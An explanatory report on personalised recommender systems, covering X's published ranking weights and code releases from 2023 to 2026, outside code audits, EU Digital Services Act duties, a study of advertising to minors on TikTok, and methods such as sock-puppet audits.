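# Opacity, bias and manipulation in personalised recommender systems: the evidence and how it is measured

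## How does a recommender decide what each person sees?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular user from a much larger pool. Most internet users encounter several a day. YouTube and TikTok use them to pick the next video, Spotify to fill playlists, Amazon to show products beside the one a shopper is viewing, news apps to arrange headlines, and Facebook, Instagram and X (Twitter until 2023) to build a feed of posts. All of these services have far more items than they can show one user. Twitter reported roughly 500 million posts a day in 2023, and any one user saw only a handful of them.

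A chronological feed, the older method, shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, and anyone can check that order from the timestamps. A personalised feed instead relies on predictions of what the user will react to, and the user cannot see those predictions. Researchers and regulators worry that outsiders cannot tell why an item appeared (opacity), that the ordering favours some content or some groups (bias), and that software built to collect reactions may learn to bypass people's judgement (manipulation).

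Many studies use the chronological feed as their baseline, but it isn't neutral, because an account that posts forty times a day takes up far more of it than an account that posts once. Personalised feeds also usually include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the two feeds often differ in which posts can appear as well as in how they are ordered.

Much of what the public knows about how recommenders work comes from X, which in 2023 became the first major social platform to publish its scoring formula. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, examined the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute and found that X uses the same standard kind of system as most major platforms. The weights and thresholds below are specific to X.

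### Gathering candidates

No platform can run its best model over hundreds of millions of posts each time someone opens the app, so the software first narrows the pool with a method that needs less computation. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the 2023 version of this step, in which the system gathered about 1,500 candidates for each request, roughly half from accounts the user followed and the rest from accounts they didn't. That was about one candidate for every 330,000 posts that day.

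A recommender can simply look up posts from accounts a user follows, but it needs a model to find promising posts from accounts they don't follow. In the notes to its code, X (2026) describes a common design for this model with two halves, or "towers". One half turns a user's characteristics and past reactions into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which works like a position on a map with many dimensions. The other half does the same for every post. The software then retrieves the posts whose positions best match the user's.

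Training determines the positions on this map, and nobody labels its regions "gardening" or "football". The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), from two TikTok engineering teams, describes the usual method. Each recorded reaction moves the user's position towards the item and away from other items drawn at random. After enough reactions, people with similar histories lie close together, and so do the things they liked. Suppose Ana and Ben have both watched the same dozen videos about sourdough, and Ben then watches one about cast-iron pans. Training moves the pan video nearer to Ben, and so nearer to Ana, who has never shown any interest in pans. In this way, a recommender learns from similar users without needing to understand what the videos are about.

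### Predicting reactions

Before it scores anything, X's software removes duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked or muted accounts. For each remaining post, a ranking model then estimates the probability that the user will react in each of several ways. In its May 2026 notes, X lists fifteen reactions. Most are positive, such as liking, replying, reposting, sharing, watching the video or following the author, but four are negative: tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting.

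The industry calls recorded reactions of this sort engagement, and some are more deliberate than others. A reply is deliberate, but dwell time, the seconds a post stays on the screen before the user scrolls on, mostly is not. In his Knight First Amendment Institute analysis, Narayanan was glad that the 2023 formula appeared to leave out dwell time, because people slow down to stare at things they would never choose to endorse. X had added it by 2026, with a small weight. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code X released in August 2026, each predicted second adds 0.004 to a post's score, so 125 predicted seconds add as much as a like with a predicted probability of 100%.

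### Adding the predictions up

The ranking step has to turn all these probabilities into one number per post. X does it with a weighted sum:

S = Σₖ wₖ pₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of reaction k, wₖ is the weight the platform gives to that reaction, and the sum runs over every reaction on the list. Posts with a higher score S appear higher in the feed.

The weights can change which post ranks higher. In an invented example, a user might well like post A, a photograph of a dog, and scroll on. The same user is less likely to like post B, a complaint about parking, but more likely to reply to it. In 2023 X gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so post B could rank above post A.

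| | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.01 | 0.135 |
| **Score** | | | **0.097** | | **0.155** |
| Reply, new weight | 5.0 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.050 |
| **Score, new weight** | | | **0.080** | | **0.070** |

Under the 2023 weights, the parking complaint ranks well above the dog post, although its chance of a reply is only one in a hundred. The weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0. With the other two weights held fixed, the dog post now ranks first, even though the posts and the user are the same. The order reverses at a reply weight of 6.25.

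The August revision left the weights for likes and reposts unchanged, but Social Media Today also reported weights of about 20 for copying a post's link and 4 for following its author. Neither action is among the reactions Li and Gao list for the 2023 system. A predicted report carried a weight of −234, a mute −59 and a block −31. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who follows each release of the code, the weight for a like has since risen to 0.708, and the weight for "not interested" has gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72.

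*A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that the weights multiply this viewer's predicted probabilities, and that the formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. The popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which comes from dividing the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5), is therefore a misreading. If the model puts the chance that our user will report the dog post at one in ten thousand, the post loses 0.0234 points for that user, which is a considerable deduction. It loses nothing for a user whose predicted chance of reporting it is zero.

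Li and Gao distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts, from the weights, which are a judgement made by the platform. X can check the forecasts against its records, since about one in ten of the posts to which the model gave a 10% chance of a like should have received one. No record could confirm in the same way that a reply is worth 27 likes, as it was in 2023, or ten, as it was in August 2026. The weights differ partly because a rare action needs a large multiplier to affect the total at all, and partly because the company wants more of some actions than others.

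Executives adjust these weights with particular results in mind. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that predicted replies had been the largest cause of users seeing "ragebait", posts written to make people angry, and that the company had responded by boosting predicted replies to friends' posts. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes the post. Bier called the change a "15x boost", but the published code seems to add 15 to the ordinary weight of 5, making it 20, four times the usual value.

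### From score to screen

According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's software makes several adjustments to the weighted sum before a user sees the posts. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%, so that one busy account cannot fill the screen. Another step spreads out posts that resemble each other. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. This discount would reverse the order in the example again if the dog post came from a stranger and the parking complaint was an original post from a followed account. The dog post's score would fall from 0.080 to 0.060, below the complaint's 0.070.

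The software then picks the top 50 posts and filters out spam, deleted posts and violent material. The filter is stricter for posts from accounts the person doesn't follow, so a post can reach only its author's followers. About 35 of the 50 make up the feed.

The recommender adds advertisements after ranking the posts. X's default method separates the posts an advertiser would accept next to its advertisement from those it would not, and it may rearrange ordinary posts so that each advertisement appears next to acceptable ones. The upper of two adjacent posts therefore may not have scored higher.

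### How recommendations become training data

The platform records what the user does with the finished feed, and those records train the next version of the model. This creates a feedback loop in which recommendations shape behaviour and that behaviour shapes later recommendations. But the records cover only what the system showed. If the model wrongly rates Ana's interest in chess as low, she sees no chess, has no chance to react to any, and leaves no evidence that the model was wrong. If the model overrates her interest, the mistake is easier to correct, because Ana will scroll past the unwanted videos and the model can learn from that.

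Platforms can weaken the loop by showing some items whose appeal they do not yet know. X's August 2026 code does this in a limited way. It can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed. This helps obscure authors get seen, but it does little for Ana if the chess posts come from large accounts.

The people who post are also part of the feedback loop. Social Media Today presented the August weights to its readers, who are largely marketers, as a reason to write posts that people will share. If they take the advice, the pool of posts changes, and the model trains on posts that its own scoring rule helped to produce. In the Knight First Amendment Institute analysis, Narayanan argues that training data matters far more than code, and that two different algorithms trained on the same data will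 behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

### Larger models

The parts of this pipeline that make predictions changed a lot in 2025 and 2026. X's 2023 ranker was a neural network that used several thousand features describing the user, the author, the post and past engagement. Engineers had chosen many of these features by hand. The version that X first published in January 2026 uses a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, adapted from the language model Grok-1. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature. The new ranker predicts a user's reactions to each candidate post from the sequence of that user's past actions, much as a language model predicts the next word from the words before it.

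X's "Grok-based" ranker predicts how a person will respond to each post, for example by replying. It is not a chatbot that reads the day's posts and chooses among them, although X does run separate models that classify posts by topic and look for spam and rule-breaking. The new ranker also scores each post independently of the other candidates, so the software can reuse scores for a few minutes when someone refreshes the feed. As before, the system combines the predictions in a weighted sum. A bigger network may predict replies more accurately, but X still decides how much a predicted reply adds to a post's score.

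The new models are also used to gather candidates. The two-tower design gives each user one position on the map, or at best a few, so a person who loves both heavy metal and knitting may be placed between the two and close to neither. Another approach turns every item into a short string of codes and has a model generate the codes of the next item, much as a language model writes a sentence. This handles mixed tastes better but is slow. The *X-Rec Technical Report*, from TikTok, describes a method that generates several positions directly on the map and retrieves the items near each. In tests, it matched the quality of the code-generating approach and ran about three and a half times as fast. TikTok has deployed it for one type of content, where it raised engagement with that content by 4.1% and engagement across the app by 0.01%. Even a 0.01% gain is worth having for a company of TikTok's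 size, which gives some idea of how finely platforms tune these systems.

### Exposure, choice, preference and opinion

A recommender directly controls only exposure, meaning what appears on a user's screen. Any further effect depends on how the user responds. Suppose a feed starts showing someone many videos in favour of fasting, which changes their exposure. If they watch the videos, their choices have changed too, but perhaps only because those videos were on offer. If they later look for such videos on a service that never recommended them, the feed may have changed a preference, meaning a lasting want. If they come to believe that fasting prevents disease, an opinion has changed, which can happen without them wanting to watch more of the videos.

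Each of these needs a different kind of evidence. Researchers can record exposure from screens or platform logs, and choice from clicks and viewing time. Measuring opinion usually requires a survey, ideally with a comparison group whose feed was not changed. Preference is the hardest of the four to measure, because a click looks the same whether someone wanted the video or found nothing better on the screen.

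## What is hidden about ranking, and does publishing the code reveal it?

People may be unable to find out why a post appeared in their feed for different reasons. *How the machine ‘thinks’* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in software that classifies and ranks, from spam filters to credit scoring: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of machine-learning models.

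Secrecy means that the company has the information and withholds it. When X published its code in January 2026, it left out the scoring weights. Its engineers knew the values, but users and researchers did not, nor did any regulator that had not demanded them.

Even when ranking code is public, most users and officials lack the technical knowledge to understand it. X's older public code repository has about 615,000 lines, according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who audited it. A computer scientist with enough time can make sense of it.

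Complexity also makes the system opaque to the people who built it. A trained ranking model may contain billions of learned numbers, and none of them corresponds to a rule such as "prefer short videos". An engineer at the company can look up every number and still not know why the model predicts that Ana will like a video about cast-iron pans.

Publishing code ends secrecy about what the code contains. It does less for people who can't read code, although AI tools have reduced that problem. Social Media Today reported that Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told users they could give a chatbot the source code and their own account data and ask what affects the visibility of their posts. Bekavac and Mayer used Anthropic's Claude to trace references between files, then verified each claim themselves. X's releases show why complexity is much harder to remove.

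### X's releases, 2023 to 2026

When Twitter first published its code, on 31 March 2023, its new owner Elon Musk promised that anyone would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown". The release fell well short of that. The political scientist Sol Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, judged it "highly redacted, incomplete", but found no sign that the published parts were fake. A former Twitter executive told Fortune (2023) that code without the training data was mostly "smoke and mirrors", and that Twitter could never release the data.

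Musk also said the company would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours and put substantial improvements in the public repository. Bekavac and Mayer count two substantive updates to that repository since then, in July 2023 and September 2025. The 2025 update added 65,319 lines in a single batch and connected Grok, X's large language model, to the code that labels, filters and ranks posts.

X then published the code for a rewritten system in a second repository on 20 January 2026, and Musk promised a new version every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" and said that it gave only a pretence of transparency. X had left out the weights, citing security, and had also withheld all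 information about the training data. The release included code for running a model but not the trained model itself, so Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms at the University of Graz, could not reproduce X's recommendations.

On 15 May X added a pipeline that outsiders could run from end to end. The small technology site Glitchwire noted that exact weights, various thresholds and some services were still missing. In July Musk promised to open-source the whole codebase, and Hutchinson (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that similar offers had previously delivered less than promised.

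The release of 13 August went much further. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which carries a long extract from TechCrunch's report, puts the new codebase at 10 to 15 times its former size. X published its working weights, which answered the January complaint about them, and the code that filters posts out. The release only partly answered the complaint about the model. Coleman told TechCrunch that outsiders could run the ranker themselves, but the public files appear to contain the design of the live ranking model without its trained values or training data.

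X has gone on revising the weights since August, so anyone who quotes one from the code needs to give the date as well.

The August release came with a tool for people who cannot read code. On a settings page called "Under the Hood", users can download a file listing the labels X has attached to their account or posts over the past month that might limit their reach. Social Media Today reported that X began by testing the tool on a random group of accounts at least a year old. According to Slashdot's extract, users must also have posted at least ten times in the past month. The tool helps users who suspect that X is quietly restricting their posts, but not those who read a lot, rarely post and want to know why particular posts appear in their feed.

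### Tracing the feed back to its sources

In November 2026 Bekavac and Mayer published the most thorough attempt so far to find out what an outsider can learn from X's code. Very few researchers had tried this on any platform. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which inspected source code directly. That audit covered 59 mobile news apps and no recommender system.

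They examined the older repository, including its September 2025 update, but none of the 2026 releases. X's help pages still referred to the older repository, and their work had begun before the new one appeared. Their findings therefore describe code that X has since rewritten, at least in the version it publishes.

Reading all 615,000 lines of code would have taken far too long, so Bekavac and Mayer used X's own announcements to choose which parts to inspect, such as Grok and the paid blue checkmark. They started from the code that assembles the finished feed and traced each part back to the source of its data. They could read how the software produced a value if the trail ended inside the repository, but called it a dead end if it led to a model, service, list or setting that X had not published.

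At each step they also checked that the live system could reach the code. X had rebuilt the feed in 2025 but left old files in place, and those files refer to 36 settings that the repository no longer defines. These settings include filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and 17 engagement weights from 2023. Without this check, an auditor would have reported all 36 as hidden settings of the current system, although no current part of the feed uses them.

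Bekavac and Mayer sorted what remained into four tiers.

| Tier | What an outsider can establish | Example from X's 2025 code |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The rule and its values | The feed drops posts more than 48 hours old |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values in use | A discount on posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, with a default of 0.75 that X can override |
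| III. Interface only | That the software asks for a judgement, but not how the judgement comes about | Grok's label for spam |
| IV. Opaque | A name | An internal list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds |

One feed decision can involve several tiers. Bekavac and Mayer followed a reply by an author with a blue checkmark as the system considered it for a viewer who did not follow that author. The age limit and the check for duplicates were fully visible. The ranking model ran on a server outside the release, so they could see that it predicted 15 reactions but not how. The software then combined the predictions using weights that X set elsewhere, and reduced the score twice, because the viewer didn't follow the author and because the post was a reply. By default, each reduction multiplied the score by 0.75. If X had kept the defaults, the post kept 56.25% of its score,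 but an outsider could not work out the score itself.

They found 13 dead ends in code that the live feed could reach. Several concerned the ranking models and several others Grok. The rest were mostly lists and settings that X maintained elsewhere, including the production values of all 30 ranking weights. The public code set all of those weights to zero, so the formula as published would have given every post the same score.

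The missing information about Grok matters because its labels could remove a post from the feed. The code contained filters, all switched off by default, for posts that Grok had marked as gore, adult content, spam or violence. It did not define spam or the separate label "low quality". Bekavac and Mayer warn against guessing what a label means from its name. They cite files that a third party extracted from Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, in which a "safety blocklist" included the websites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

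Another Grok label marked posts as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X used this label only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicted this, since no filter or ranking step used it. But the software could also record how many left-wing, right-wing and neutral posts each identified viewer had received. That logging was off by default, and the repository did not show whether X had turned it on. A code audit can thus reveal a mechanism that nobody outside X would have known to ask about, but may not establish whether it is running.

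The later releases appear to close some of these gaps. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that the August 2026 release includes working weights, visibility filters and the Phoenix ranking model. In the 2025 code, Phoenix was an alternative ranker, switched off by default. The published weights show which reactions the formula rewards, a question Bekavac and Mayer had listed as unanswerable.

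Grok's prompts still appear to be missing from the public code, and in several places X seems to have replaced a real cut-off with a dummy value of 9.99. Some switches are also missing. In November X introduced labels for posts that fish for replies, and according to its notes, predicted replies to these posts don't count towards their ranking. The public code omits the last switch needed to put this into effect, so outsiders can only infer that X has turned it on.

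### What code cannot show

Publishing all of X's code would not show which posts the trained model favours. The code that scores a post mostly multiplies inputs by numbers the model learned from its training data. In Engadget's article, Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University asked above all for that data, because a model that learns from biased data may stay biased whatever else its designers do.

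Published code reveals less about ranking when a company moves a decision from the code into a trained model, as X did with the blue checkmark. The checkmark once identified notable accounts that Twitter had verified, and X now sells it with a subscription. Bekavac and Mayer report that in 2023 the code multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for other viewers. Anyone who could read code could see that paying increased a post's reach. By 2025 those multipliers were gone or no longer ran. Instead, the checkmark was one of the ranking model's inputs, and it could raise a post's score, lower it or make no difference, depending on what the model had learned.

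Nobody could settle this by reading, but someone with access to the live model could settle it by experiment. Bekavac and Mayer suggest scoring the same posts twice, once with the checkmark and once without, and comparing the results. A model too complex to read can therefore still be studied by anyone allowed to run it. Thickstun is right that decisions are moving out of the engineers' understanding as well as out of public view, but X's engineers can still measure what the model does whenever they like, and outsiders mostly can't.

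X's software stores the labels that Grok, a language model, gives each post, and the feed uses them. An auditor who later ran the same post through the same model might get different labels. Even with Grok's prompts, auditors would therefore need the stored labels to know why a post had disappeared.

Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs. Messing found that the 2023 files looked genuine, which is some reassurance, but a genuine file can be out of date, incomplete or overridden by a setting on the company's servers. Bekavac and Mayer checked that code was reachable by following the connections in the release, but X may connect the parts differently in practice.

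People on both sides of politics have long suspected Twitter, now X, of manipulating whose posts get seen. According to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from a German media research institute, many conservatives believed Twitter was restricting their reach under its former chief executive Jack Dorsey, while Musk's critics now accuse him of boosting himself and his allies. Publishing the code will not settle either complaint if nobody can check that it matches the running system.

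Musk seems to accept this. In July 2026 he said that independent third parties would check whether the live system matched the public code, according to *马斯克推动X全面开源* (IT之家, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology news outlet. At the time, X had not named the auditors or described how they would work. They would need access to X's servers and would have to repeat the check regularly, because X often changes the weights.

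Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. Spammers who knew the exact threshold for a spam label could stay just below it, and the Knight First Amendment Institute raised a similar worry in 2023 about people using the published formula to manipulate the feed. Full publication could therefore make manipulation easier, and it would still leave the trained model unexplained. The alternative is to give regulators, auditors and approved researchers access to material that the public never sees.

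### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) combines public disclosure with private access. Its strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These are the duties that bear most on recommenders:

- **Article 27** requires platforms to describe the "main parameters" of their recommenders in plain language, with the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.
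- **Articles 34 and 35** require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, for example to elections, public health and children. The law names the design of recommenders as one source of risk.
- **Article 37** requires an independent audit every year.
- **Article 40** lets regulators demand an explanation of how a recommender works, and gives researchers two routes to data. Article 40(12) covers public data. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, for researchers whom the authorities have vetted.

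Article 38 adds a duty to offer a feed without profiling.

None of this requires a company to publish source code, and X's releases were voluntary. The DSA does not mention source code among the data vetted researchers may request, though Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in Article 40(4) that excludes it.

How much a platform must disclose about ranking depends largely on what counts as a "main parameter". The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compared the first round of DSA audits and found that platforms had supplied their own definitions or none at all. Snap took the phrase to mean the "primary factors determining output", while TikTok took it to mean "broad categories of signals", namely information about the user, information about the content, and the user's interactions. X and Google (for YouTube) gave their auditors no definition. Under TikTok's definition,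 a platform can comply by listing those three categories, which apply to nearly every recommender in use. A stricter definition might require it to disclose, for example, that a reply counts ten times as much as a like.

The auditors' methods differed just as widely. YouTube's auditor changed a user's settings and compared the recommendations before and after, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute considered the most robust approach. Pinterest's auditor inspected documentation and code to confirm that opting out of profiling affected the recommender. Facebook's auditor seems to have worked mainly from documents, interviews with managers and a sample change to one recommender. X's auditor cut back its planned testing because the experts it needed were unavailable. All four were checking compliance with the same articles, but clean reports from different auditors are hardly comparable.

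*The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) adds that official auditors have borrowed most of their methods from financial reporting and IT controls. Financial accounts can be checked against the same year's receipts, but a recommender's behaviour varies from user to user and from week to week. A document that was accurate when the auditor read it may therefore reveal little about what a particular teenager saw.

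The information that platforms give users can also be wrong. *Towards transparent recommender systems* (Wengeler, Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who tested TikTok's explanations of why it had recommended a video. TikTok told one account that it had commented on similar videos, although that account had never commented on anything.

### A test of advertising to minors on TikTok

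Article 28(2) of the DSA bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling. Solarova and colleagues tested TikTok's compliance by observing what it delivered to automated accounts. They ran the accounts in pairs with the same gender, interest and German location, one registered as 16 or 17 years old and the other as 20 or 21. For ten days in December 2025, each account spent an hour a day on TikTok, watching, liking and saving videos that matched its interest and skipping the rest.

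The analysis covers three pairs of accounts, one each for beauty, fitness and gaming. The researchers dropped a fourth pair, for politics, because neither software nor people could classify its videos reliably. The six accounts received 7,095 videos, and a vision-language model classified 1,346 (19%) as containing advertising. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model's classification of the advertising type in roughly nine out of ten.

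The researchers divided the advertising into three types. In formal advertisements, somebody pays TikTok to show the video. In disclosed advertising, a brand promotes itself or pays a creator, and the creator labels the video. Undisclosed advertising is the same without the label. For each type, they measured how closely the advertising matched the account's interest. If 60% of the advertisements that reach a beauty account are about beauty, compared with 20% for accounts of the same age with other interests, the profiling effect is 40 percentage points.

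The researchers found no evidence that TikTok profiled minors for formal advertisements, so the company complied with the law on this measure. The minors interested in fitness and gaming also saw far less advertising than the matching adults, at 5% and 6% of their videos compared with 23% and 24%. Among the beauty accounts, the minor's share was slightly higher than the adult's, at 26% compared with 23%. But the disclosed and undisclosed advertising that minors saw closely followed their interests. The profiling effect was five to eight times as large as for formal advertisements shown to adults, and it was strongest for undisclosed advertising.

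TikTok can comply with Article 28(2) and still produce this result because of how the DSA defines an advertisement. Under Article 3(r), a post counts as an advertisement only if the platform itself is paid to promote it. When a cosmetics company pays an influencer and TikTok gets nothing, the ban does not apply. Solarova and colleagues want the EU to widen the definition and extend the ban to match.

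The study is small, with one pair of accounts per interest in one country, and TikTok knew the minors' ages only from the birth dates entered at registration. The "profiling" could also have arisen without TikTok aiming advertising at children, because a recommender that shows beauty videos to people who like them will show them sponsored beauty videos too, unless something stops it. The effect on a 16-year-old is much the same either way, but the regulatory remedy is different, since TikTok would have to detect unlabelled advertising before it could stop personalising it.

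Bekavac and Mayer leave open whether the definition also covers posts promoted through X's paid checkmark. They report that the European consumer organisation BEUC argued in July 2026 that posts which gain reach through a subscription should carry an advertising label. But subscribers pay a flat fee rather than a fee for each post, and the DSA refers to payment "specifically for promoting that information".

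### Enforcement and researchers' access to data

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, none of which concerned ranking. It found the design of X's checkmark deceptive because the checkmark looks like verification but requires only a subscription. It also faulted X's advertising archive and its treatment of researchers who asked for data. The Commission has opened a formal investigation into the risks of Grok's deployment in the EU, and proceedings against TikTok over addictive design and default settings for minors.

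Researchers can face obstacles even when a platform grants them access. Wengeler and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, wanted to know whether TikTok amplified some parties more than others before the German election of February 2025. They got access to public data under Article 40(12), but TikTok gives non-academic researchers less access than university researchers. They had to upload an analysis script, wait while TikTok reviewed its output, and then download totals. They never saw the individual records, so they could not check the totals.

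The data also described accounts and videos, but not what TikTok had recommended. To study recommendations, the team had to create accounts and train them by hand, which kept the study small. These accounts revealed internal labels that TikTok uses to vary the feed. Some videos that the team considered political had no political label. Because TikTok had not published its criteria, the researchers could not tell whether the recommender had made a mistake or used a different definition of "political".

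Article 40(4) should help more, because it covers data that only the company holds. By mid-July 2025 the Commission had adopted detailed rules that let vetted researchers request personalised recommendations, records of users' interactions and information about internal experiments. Wengeler and colleagues welcomed this but feared that platforms would share less data than the rules provide for, as they felt TikTok had done with public data.

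Bekavac and Mayer treat their 13 dead ends as a list of things to request by this route. A researcher who has read the code can ask for the value of a named switch, the prompt behind Grok's spam label, or the scores of a hundred matched posts with and without the checkmark. A general request for "information about the algorithm" will probably get a help page.

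## How do outsiders measure a system they cannot see inside?

Researchers without a platform's internal data can recruit or invent users, record what the recommender shows each of them, and compare the records. Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development took the same approach in the 1970s, when they developed "audit studies" to detect racial discrimination in housing. Other researchers later sent employers matching CVs under names such as Emily and Lakisha. If the researchers assign the names at random and send enough CVs, only the name can explain a consistent difference in the replies.

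In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed auditing online platforms in the same way. One of their examples is SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines launched in 1960. Travel agents tended to book the first flight on the screen, so American adjusted the sorting to put its own flights there. Agents and rival airlines noticed because the top flight was often longer and more expensive than the alternatives, and in 1984 the regulator ordered the operators of booking systems to disclose their sorting criteria and weights. A biased feed is harder to spot because each user sees a different one and a single odd recommendation could have many causes, so auditors need many observations and a planned comparison.

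### The main designs

Sandvig and colleagues described five ways to audit a platform: reading the code, asking or observing ordinary users, collecting pages automatically (scraping), running fake accounts (sock puppets), and hiring people as testers. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) used a similar list to sort 62 published audits of search engines, advertising systems, recommenders and other software. Bandy's list also includes the "carrier puppet", a fake user whose activity affects real people. For example, an auditor might place a real job advertisement to see whether the platform shows it to fewer women than men.

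Only 8 of the 62 audits examined recommenders, while 25 examined search engines. Seven of the eight tested for what Bandy calls distortion, such as favouring one political side or a handful of news outlets. The other tested for discrimination between groups of people.

Neither list has a separate category for experiments that change real users' feeds. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) sorts 144 studies by whether their data came from a real platform or a model, and by whether they compared groups that received different recommendations. The table combines these schemes but leaves out code audits.

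| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping: software requests pages directly | What the platform holds, and results that do not depend on the user | What a personalised feed contains |
| Sock-puppet accounts: software imitates users | How the recommender responds to a chosen behaviour | How many real people get the same response |
| Volunteers' accounts or browsers: software records real feeds | What those people see | Whether the ranking or their own habits caused it |
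| Data donation: users download their records and pass them on | Past activity, including activity on phones | Anything the platform leaves out of the file |
| Reordering extension: a browser add-on changes a live feed | How a new ranking affects real people | The effect of posts the platform never sent |
| Randomised settings: volunteers use a feed option chosen by lot | How an existing option affects people | The effect of a feed the platform does not offer |
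| Platform experiment: the company changes feeds at random | Effects across very large numbers of people | Anything the company declines to test or publish |
| Simulation: researchers build a model of the platform | What follows from stated assumptions | Whether real users and platforms fit them |

Scraping works best on public catalogues. In 2014 The Atlantic requested one Netflix page after another and counted 76,897 categories of film, including "Critically-acclaimed Emotional Underdog Movies". Its journalists learned how Netflix divided its catalogue, but not which categories it would show a particular subscriber.

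Sandvig and colleagues thought that scraping and sock puppets might break American computer-crime law, because platforms' terms of service usually forbid automated access. They preferred paid human testers, although they found it absurd that the law might let people carry out tests that it forbade programs to run. The legal risk has since eased. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) cite a 2018 ruling, in a case bearing Sandvig's name, as allowing researchers to break terms of service. They also consulted a law clinic before running fake accounts on X.

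Real users behave realistically, but their memories are unreliable, so researchers prefer to record their feeds automatically. Horus, a browser add-on, captured 16.7 million tweets as they appeared on volunteers' screens between October 2022 and January 2024. These records show what people saw, but not why. Someone's feed may be angry because they follow angry people, or because the recommender picked out the angriest posts from the mostly calm people they follow.

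To separate the two, researchers have to change something at random. A browser extension that reorders the feed lets them do this without the company's permission. The extension scores the posts that the platform sends to the browser and moves some up or down before the volunteer sees them. Researchers randomly choose which volunteers get the new order. They can also pay volunteers to switch to a setting that the platform already offers, usually the chronological feed. In a "switchback" experiment, each person alternates between conditions, which removes differences between people from the comparison, but the effects of one period can carry over into the next.

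A company can run the same kind of experiment on a far larger scale. Twitter's researchers compared ranked and chronological feeds in a multi-year trial of nearly two million users. Morosini and colleagues consider platform experiments the strongest way to establish cause, but note that they are rare and happen only when the company wants them.

### A sock-puppet audit, step by step

*Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026), a report from the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Slovakia, describes how its researchers used fake accounts to test whether TikTok pulls users towards divisive topics, and towards one side of those topics.

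The researchers first wrote a profile for each puppet account, with a name, gender, date of birth and country. Each profile also had an interest in vaccines, climate change, US politics or the flat-earth theory, and a stance for or against. Cooking served as a neutral interest for comparison. The researchers had to open the accounts partly by hand, because a platform may ask new users to give a phone number or solve a puzzle designed to block software.

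In the training phase, the puppets searched for their topics and watched only videos that matched their interests, to train TikTok's recommendations. The researchers then ran the puppets on the recommended feed for about an hour a day. Software transcribed each video's soundtrack and sent the transcript, description and author's name to OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1, which labelled the topic and stance. Under a fixed rule, a puppet watched a video to the end, liked it and bookmarked it if it matched the puppet's topic and stance or, for puppets interested in cooking, if it was about cooking. The puppets skipped everything else after a second or two, because several seconds spent on a fifteen-second video already count as a sign of interest.

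The software logged every video with its author, length, transcript, labels and the puppet's action. The researchers checked GPT-4.1's labelling against 350 videos they had collected and classified by hand. It got the topic right in 95% to 98% of cases, depending on the topic, and the stance in 90% to 100%, although the stance test used only 50 videos per topic. If the model mistakes, say, a video mocking vaccine sceptics for one supporting them, the puppet gives TikTok the wrong signal and the researchers also count the video on the wrong side.

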